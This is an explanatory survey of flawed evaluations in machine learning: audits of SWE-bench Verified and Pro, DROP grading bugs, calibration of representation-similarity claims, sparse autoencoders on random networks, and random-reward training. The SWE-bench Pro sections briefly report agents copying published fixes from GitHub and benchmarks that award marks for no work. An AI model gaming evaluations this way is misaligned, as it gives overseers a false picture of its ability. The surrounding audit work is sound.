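Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for wrong patches that pass the tests, whereas the audit looked for correct patches that fail them. They used language models to write stronger tests for half of the 500 problems, partly by inventing plausible but faulty patches and adding tests to catch them. They then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard (an *agent* is a model together with its harness). Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78 per cent) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

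In their example, a Django patch has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only the password "secret". Twenty-five patches worked for that password but would fail if the password were stored as a number. The issue doesn't seem to mention numeric passwords, so one of OpenAI's auditors might have called the new test too wide. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen tests that were too specific to the original fix, but the example shows how hard it is to tell a thorough test from one that is too wide.

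When a model scores near 80 per cent, some correct patches may have failed and some wrong ones may have passed. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used stronger tests to examine the official leaderboard. The scores of its top ten agents spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 but only 3.6 points in September 2026, when none of the 45 possible pairs differed significantly. Correcting the results with the stronger tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise.

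Together those ten agents solved 91 per cent of the problems, which also exceeds the ceiling of 83.6. Individually they scored only 76 to 80 per cent, at a time when Vals AI had models at 97. The official list was presumably missing the newer models, which can make a leaderboard look flat.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The higher figure matches the score that R&D World (2026) lists for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

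OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

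The SWE-bench Verified calculation gives a ceiling for each count. The last column is the number of tasks the best model passed minus the number of sound tasks.

| Benchmark and count | Tasks | Flawed | Simple ceiling | Best score | Flawed tasks the best model must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI's engineers | 500 | 82 | 83.6% | 97.0% | at least 67 |
| Pro, agents and a researcher | 731 | 200 | 72.6% | 80.3% | at least 56 |
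| Pro, engineers | 731 | 249 | 65.9% | 80.3% | at least 105 |

The score of 80.3 per cent is above both ceilings for SWE-bench Pro, partly because models can still pass some of the broken tasks. Some have low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4 per cent (about 69).

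If a model could pass all of those, the ceilings would rise to about 77 and 75 per cent. Mythos 5's score, the best, is still higher, so it must also have passed some tasks whose main fault should make correct solutions fail. There must be at least 26 such passes by the first count, or 36 by the second. Weak tests can't explain them, so the explanation must be memory, good guesses, copied answers or mistakes in the audit.

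The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Other tests have a similar weakness. In April 2026, a Berkeley team found that several well-known agent benchmarks could award full marks for no work (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

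### Repairing the instrument

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026 by a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The most common faults were in the grading software or its set-up (247 tasks) and in tests that required something the instructions never stated (141). Another 34 tasks had inadequate tests. In one, a model had to add a cache, which stores results for later use, but the tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

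Dan and colleagues counted 480 faulty tasks, many more than OpenAI, because they included every task that needed its own change, even a small change to grading files. In their last round of automated audits, language models flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents had judged broken. The match is probably a coincidence, because Dan and colleagues ran that round after two earlier rounds of repairs, and their engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks.

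The team also cut off agents' access to the internet. One leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once it could no longer reach GitHub. The 114 lost tasks are 15.6 per cent of the original benchmark. It isn't clear that the 80.3 per cent run contained any copying, but an effect of this size would be enough to raise a model's score above either ceiling.

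Dan and colleagues ran two controls on the repaired benchmark. The programmers' original fixes passed all 642 tasks, so a perfect score was possible, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, failed all of them. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent, failing four tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2 per cent.

The rise from 80.3 to 99.4 per cent reflects both better models and better tasks, so individual tasks are more informative than the totals. One task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. The hidden test checks for the name "Sample", but the old instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app", and none had passed. After the team added a phrase about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems it compared solved the task. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every agent tested on the old version had failed the same 18, and all the leading systems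 now solve 15 of them. The shared failures in these cases were mostly an artifact of the wording.

The repaired benchmark now has an ordinary ceiling of 100 per cent. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between the top systems no longer reflect ability, and that a model can still remember a fix it saw in training even when the internet is blocked. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that many benchmark faults surface only when agents become strong enough to reach them, which helps explain why audits of both benchmarks came so late.

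### Ties from pass-or-fail grading

Even a sound test can make good models look equal if it records only a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. On the official scores, the top ten models fall into three groups that differ significantly. When they regraded the same runs by whether each beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten formed a single group. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, and the new grade didn't record by how much.

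A harder pass mark separated the top models again but failed to separate the weaker ones. When the mark was the contest winner's score, 89 per cent of the models released by the end of 2025 got zero on every contest, even though they differ in ability and the human contest ratings rank them.

### A floor on the DROP reading test

In an older case, grading software showed that it can keep scores close to zero. DROP is a test in which a model reads a paragraph and then counts, sorts or calculates to answer a question about it. In 2023 the company Hugging Face added DROP to its public leaderboard of open models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face's analysis, traces the low scores to two faults.

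The first was in the normalization of answers. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model writes "10", two line breaks and then "Passage:" as it starts on another example. The grader processed this in the following order:

1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break did not count as a space, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon.
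3. It converted every piece that was a number to decimal form. The answer key's "10" became "10.0", but the model's "10" was still attached to a word and did not change.
4. It removed the line breaks, which finally separated "10" from "passage".

The grader then compared the two sets of words. The model's set contained "10" and the key's contained "10.0", so a correct answer scored zero.

The second fault was that the software cut off each answer at the first full stop, which is the same character as a decimal point. A model that was about to write 12.25 got only as far as 12. Every model scored zero on questions with decimal answers, which would be surprising if the cause were ability.

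The same rule also penalized models for imitating the prompt well. The prompt contained several worked examples, and the better models often answered correctly and then went on to write another example, with no full stop until the end of its first sentence. DROP's score is a form of F1, so extra words lower the precision. If the right answer is one word and the model's set has *n* words including that one, precision is 1/*n* and recall is 1, which gives

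F1 = 2 / (*n* + 1).

In Hugging Face's example the set has seven words, so the model would have scored only 0.25 even with the number correctly normalized.

To test this explanation, Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break instead and rescored them. The new scores correlated closely with the models' results on the other tests. The correction was approximate because it could not restore decimals that the software had already cut off. In 10 per cent of cases, the right answer was a decimal and the model had written the beginning correctly.

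The leaderboard's software had followed the official DROP code closely, so checking it against the original would not have revealed the faults. Hugging Face estimated that correct results would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes later problems with the leaderboard's mathematics test, which led the company to re-evaluate all 3,751 submitted models with a new answer checker in February 2025.

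## Neural networks that appear to converge on one representation

Several research groups have compared the internal activity of neural networks and found that networks with different designs and training data become more alike as they get better. This may be a real regularity, but some of the usual measures of similarity also rise as networks get bigger, even if the networks have nothing in common.

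A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its *representation* of the input. The length of the list is the layer's *dimension*, or width. One network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the first number in one list has no particular relation to the first number in the other. Researchers therefore compare the networks indirectly, by giving both the same *n* inputs and checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. This works even for a vision model and a language model, if one gets photographs and the other gets their captions.

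*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts the average representation from each list, then multiplies the lists for inputs *i* and *j* number by number and adds up the products. The total, *K*<sub>ij</sub>, is large when the network represents the two inputs similarly. With *L*<sub>ij</sub> as the same quantity in the second network,

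CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>² · Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub>²),

where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*, including *i* = *j*. The result is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match exactly, apart from overall scale.

To compute *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*, the researcher lists each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each of the two networks, often with *k* = 10, and finds the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. It depends on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

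### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and networks trained on either should learn to represent the same underlying world.

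Part of the case is mathematical. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In an idealized version of this task, the best representation makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

which measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only for one-to-one records. They doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in free speech.

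The rest of the case is experimental. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

The highest overlap between the two kinds of model was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten, so the models clearly have something in common, but they disagree about most neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They chose neighbour overlap after CKA showed only a very weak trend, and argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

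### How width raises CKA

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can seem more alike than they are. One is the width of their layers.

Suppose two unrelated networks each represent every one of *n* inputs with *d* independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself, *K*<sub>ii</sub>, is then about *d*, because it is the sum of *d* squares that average 1. Its similarity to a different input averages 0, and the square of that similarity averages *d*.

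In the numerator of CKA, the *n* terms that compare an input with itself are each about *d*², and the other terms cancel out on average, which leaves *nd*². Each sum of squares in the denominator has the same *nd*², plus about *n*² terms for different inputs that average *d*. So, ignoring small corrections,

CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*).

CKA counts each input's similarity to itself as agreement between the two networks. In a wide layer, random lists of activations are nearly unrelated to one another, so self-similarity makes up most of the similarity pattern.

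Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. In unrelated networks, the two lists of neighbours are random sets of *k* inputs out of *n* − 1. Each neighbour on one list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the other, so the expected score is also *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width.

| Dimension *d* | CKA of unrelated networks, 1,000 inputs | CKA of unrelated networks, 10,000 inputs | Neighbour overlap (*k* = 10), 1,000 inputs |
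|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Width also inflates the scores of networks that are related. If their CKA would be *c* with unlimited inputs, the same counting gives a score of about (*d* + *cn*)/(*d* + *n*). With 1,000 inputs, two networks whose true value is 0.25 would score 0.32 at 100 dimensions and 0.63 at 1,000. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the score tends to 1 as the width grows.

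The numbers in real representations are not independent, which makes the problem smaller. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA when one network's inputs are randomly re-paired with the other's. It is

√(*r*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub>) / (*n* − 1),

where *r* is each layer's *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary substantially. A pair of layers with 4,096 dimensions but an effective dimension of only 50 would have a baseline of 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, not 0.80. Still, when Gröger and colleagues compared real vision models on a fixed set of 1,024 pictures, the score that chance could produce rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

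### Choosing the best of many layers

The other problem is that nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues, like many others, therefore compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high even when there is nothing to find. A researcher who tests a hundred useless drugs and reports only the best result has the same problem. If *M* layer pairs have an average score of *μ* by chance, and their scores vary around it by about *σ*, Gröger and colleagues show that

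expected best score ≤ *μ* + *Cσ*√(log *M*),

where *C* is a constant. Two networks with 2 layers each have 4 layer pairs, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384. That makes the last term about 2.6 times as large. The formula is an upper limit, and it holds whether or not the layer pairs are independent. Neighbouring layers in real networks tend to be alike, so the true inflation is usually smaller, but deeper networks still get more chances at a high score.

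### Calibration by shuffling

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues measure how high the score gets when the pictures and captions no longer belong together. With 500 shuffles, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest. This is the observed score.
2. Shuffle the captions at random among the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
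3. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers again, and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 shuffled scores.
5. Sort all 501 scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. The 476th is the threshold *τ*. If the networks were unrelated, the observed score would exceed it at most 5 per cent of the time.
6. Report (observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or zero if the observed score does not exceed *τ*.

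Shuffling is a null control because it removes only the link between each picture and its caption. It leaves each network's representations unchanged, including their width and effective dimension. A perfect match still scores 1 after calibration.

Step 3 has to repeat the search for the best layers because the observed score came from such a search. Suppose a researcher instead set a separate 5 per cent threshold for each layer pair from that pair's shuffled scores. With 100 independent layer pairs and two unrelated networks, the chance that at least one pair would beat its threshold is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 per cent. Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial networks made of random numbers. Scores still rose with depth when they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the best, but stayed flat when they repeated the whole search after each shuffle. The shuffle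 must also be the same for every layer, because separate shuffles would break the natural resemblance between layers and so change how high the best score gets by chance.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 captioned pictures. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score rose with the language model's ability.

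| Measure | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. The trend in CKA weakened a great deal, though a moderate correlation of 0.45 remained. All 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than chance on both measures, so calibration mostly weakened the increase in CKA with ability, not the similarity itself.

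Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on local relationships, meaning which inputs are near which, but not on one overall arrangement. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student, and see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. They also point out that no independent measure of true similarity exists to check the scores against, so a missing trend is a lack of evidence for convergence, not proof that it isn't happening.

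The original results largely hold after calibration, because Huh and colleagues based their case on neighbour overlap, which calibration barely affects. They had also already reported that the trend was clearer when they considered fewer neighbours. However, the experiments no longer support the broader claim that whole representations are becoming the same.

### An artifact in the correction

The weaker trend in CKA may be partly an artifact. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold tends to come from the layer with the largest effective dimension, because chance alone gives that layer the highest CKA. The observed score may come from a different layer. The made-up figures below show what can happen.

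| Language model | Layer A, score (chance) | Layer B, score (chance) | Best score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.20) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Large | 0.36 (0.05) | 0.32 (0.30) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The larger model agrees better with the vision model at layer A, where chance contributes little to the score. Calibrating layer A alone would give 0.26 for the small model and 0.33 for the large one. But the chance level at layer B rises faster than the best score does, so the calibrated result falls. The correction guards against false positives, as intended, but it isn't a reliable way to compare how strongly two pairs of networks agree.

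Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

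In all four families, the threshold followed the layer with the highest chance level. The raw score grew faster than the threshold only in Pythia, where the trend survived calibration. In the other three families, the trend disappeared, reversed or shrank. Shi and colleagues could also estimate the thresholds from each network's own representations, without pairing it with another network. They combined these estimates with the raw scores to predict which of two Pythia results would be higher after calibration. This gave a definite prediction for 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct.

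When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, calibrated CKA still rose with model size in every family. They conclude that overall convergence is an open question. One result counts against their explanation, because they expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they calibrated each layer pair before choosing the best, but it reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each in this test, and three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

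Their results also cast doubt on one row of Gröger and colleagues' table. The corrected version of CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself, so its average after shuffling is exactly zero. For 1,024 inputs and a single pair of layers, Shi and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.0014. Calibration should therefore subtract very little, and in Shi and colleagues' four families it changed the trend by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues, however, report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The two teams calculated the trend differently, one across all models and the other within each family, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

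### How local the agreement is

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of candidates searched. With 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of the set, and they may not be very close. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

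Their example is a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may choose the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

Some of the fall comes from how the overlap is defined, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. The overlap of 0.008 is still roughly 12,000 times what chance would produce. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the closest 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap held steady as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues found the same on sets of up to 16,384 pictures and agree that the change of scale explains at least part of the drop.

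But a finer scale doesn't have to reduce the overlap. Shi and colleagues compared copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 picture captions, the overlap between copies at *k* = 10 stayed almost constant, while the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The copies are a positive control, showing that the measure can detect fine agreement where it exists. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but much less on which items within them are most similar.

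This makes the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis somewhat misleading. Koepke and colleagues argue that the neighbour overlap that survived calibration and the CKA trend that didn't both reflect the same coarse agreement. They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its overlap with vision models was much weaker with a million candidates, and that it levelled off for recent models even in the original test.

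### Relationships and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA uses all the inputs and depends on how similar they are, while neighbour overlap uses only the nearest inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these differences, using the same 204 model pairs and calibration.

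They needed a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances, so they chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through other inputs. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. It rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues concluded that relationships are converging across the whole set as well as locally.

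Shi and colleagues show that the two scores are too closely related to count as separate evidence. A spanning tree has to connect every input, and the shortest link from each input is to its nearest neighbour, so every tree contains all the nearest-neighbour links. These made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join clusters and show the wider arrangement, matched more often than chance in at least 93 per cent of model pairs. But Shi and colleagues report a test for a trend with model size in only one family, and the result was inconclusive. The trees therefore add some evidence that networks share a wider structure, but little evidence that they are converging on it.

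You and colleagues' work on distances is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *D*<sub>A</sub> − log *D*<sub>B</sub>| / *t*),

where *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller *t* makes the test stricter. (They call this setting *τ*, the letter used for the calibration threshold above.) A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network keeps 91 per cent of its weight at *t* = 1, 39 per cent at *t* = 0.1 and almost none at *t* = 0.01.

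| Strictness *t* | Neighbour overlap remaining | Spanning-tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as the test got stricter, as You and colleagues acknowledge. These figures are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 15 per cent. The increase with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. Bigger networks agreed more about which inputs are related, but the improvement was less clear when the distances between inputs also had to match.

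Gröger and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. They used a version of CKA that counts only inputs very close together, with a width setting of 0.1. It scored nearly every model pair close to 1 before calibration and about zero after. But this measure probably could not have detected agreement. Koepke and colleagues' figures for DINOv2 imply that a picture and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 are typically about 0.63 apart, if each representation has length 1. With a width of 0.1, a pair that far apart gets a weight of about two billionths. Each picture then counts as similar only to itself in any network, so the raw score is close to 1 and shuffling the captions makes no difference.

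### A preprocessing step that reverses both trends

Calibration doesn't determine which version of a representation to compare. Language models often produce vectors in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and these can dominate every similarity. Huh and colleagues therefore cut off values above the 95th percentile before rescaling each vector to the same length, and later studies of the hypothesis have generally done the same.

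Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models with vision models, with and without the cut-off on extreme values, and subtracted the average shuffled score. With the cut-off, the trend with model size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92, so the larger language models looked less like the vision models on both measures. There is a good reason to trim extreme values, since a handful of them can otherwise determine which inputs count as neighbours. But they are also part of what the network computes, and in this family the direction of the trend depends on whether the researcher keeps them.

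## Untrained networks and random rewards that score as well as the real thing

Shuffling captions shows what the similarity score is when captions are no longer paired with their pictures. Researchers have run the same kind of control on two other well-known results, removing the supposed cause of a score to see whether the score would fall. In one, a method for explaining how language models work internally often scored about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. In the other, a model trained on mathematics with random rewards improved nearly as much as one trained with correct rewards.

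### Sparse autoencoders and automatic explanations

The individual numbers in a language model's layers are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers. This can work if only a few concepts are active at a time.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to separate these concepts, which researchers call *features*. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, it takes a layer's list of numbers *x* and computes

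*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), then *x̂* = *M*<sup>T</sup>*c*.

Here *M* is a table of learned weights, *b* a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *c* gives the strength of one feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from the features. Training minimizes

(sum of squared differences between *x* and *x̂*) + *α* × (sum of the entries of *c*).

The first part penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the use of many features at once.

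An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers have a language model explain and score them:

1. Collect passages of text in which the feature is active.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. Give the model only the description and ask it to predict how active the feature will be in other passages.
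4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. This is the feature's score.

GPT-4 described one feature as the letter W and words beginning with it, and that description scored 0.55. Its description of another feature, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so it was useless. Cunningham and colleagues found that their features scored far higher on average than random directions in the same layer or features found by several older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

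### Features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to three kinds of random versions of the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the network before training. For the second, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

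They also ran a noise control, which kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so the network could not tell which word it was reading.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to classify whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. These classifications were scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the random networks' activity about as well as the trained network's. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

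The noise control rules out the simplest artifact, a grader that gives every description a high score. The score does measure some property, but random networks have it too. A random network is still a fixed function, so it produces similar activity each time it receives the word "court". An autoencoder can find the direction that matches this activity, and "the word court" accurately describes that direction.

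The argument is exact for a single layer of random weights. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* lists which few concepts are present and *D* gives each concept its direction. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise.

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but *z* is the same, so the output is still a combination of the same few concepts. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. They leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

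### Measures that tell the networks apart

Heap and colleagues did find one simple measure that separated them, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. This entropy is low for a feature that responds to only one or a few tokens.

| Network | Score for descriptions (largest model) | Entropy over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | High | Low, with no such rise |
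| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | High throughout |

Entropy alone would not work as a quality score, because meaningless features also have high entropy. Only the trained network has features that are both explainable and, in later layers, spread over many tokens.

Another test is to remove a feature and see how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that responded to apostrophes, it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. A random network can also have an apostrophe feature, but it cannot predict text, so removing the feature would have no sensible effect.

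The two papers' results are compatible because they come from different null controls. Cunningham and colleagues kept the trained network and replaced the learned directions with random ones, which tests whether the autoencoder adds anything. Heap and colleagues kept the autoencoder and replaced the trained network with an untrained one, which tests whether the network's training adds anything. An autoencoder that found only single-word features would score better than random directions, but no better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

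*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, had already used the second kind of control. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision, and some popular methods produced much the same map after the researchers randomized the network's weights. Heap and colleagues recommend using the control routinely. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in untrained ones, though they don't rule it out.

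### Training with random rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. It answers each problem several times, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, GRPO, then computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

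Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checking program with progressively worse ones. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
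| it is correct, with only one problem to practise on | 26.0 |
| it matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Changing the probability of a random reward made little difference to the final score. Rewarding 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent of answers eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. Rewarding none changed nothing, as expected, because every advantage is then zero.

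The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a contest whose problems are newer than the models. Correct rewards clearly worked best there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Wrong and random rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

The paper reports identical gains on MATH-500 and AMC, another set of contest problems, of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for the format, wrong-answer and random rewards. Since the two sets have different questions and scoring, a copying error is much more likely than three coincidences.

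Any explanation has to account for two things: where the extra right answers came from, and why random rewards pushed the model towards them.

### Higher scores without any training

Shao and colleagues first tried to explain the extra right answers by examining how the model wrote its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the rest 28.0 per cent. (A table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent.

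Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, which fits the idea that the rewards bring out a habit of using Python that helps only some models. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

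*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task beat the standard Qwen prompt by 19.4 points. The paper describes such a prompt as the kind of placeholder text designers use to fill a page.

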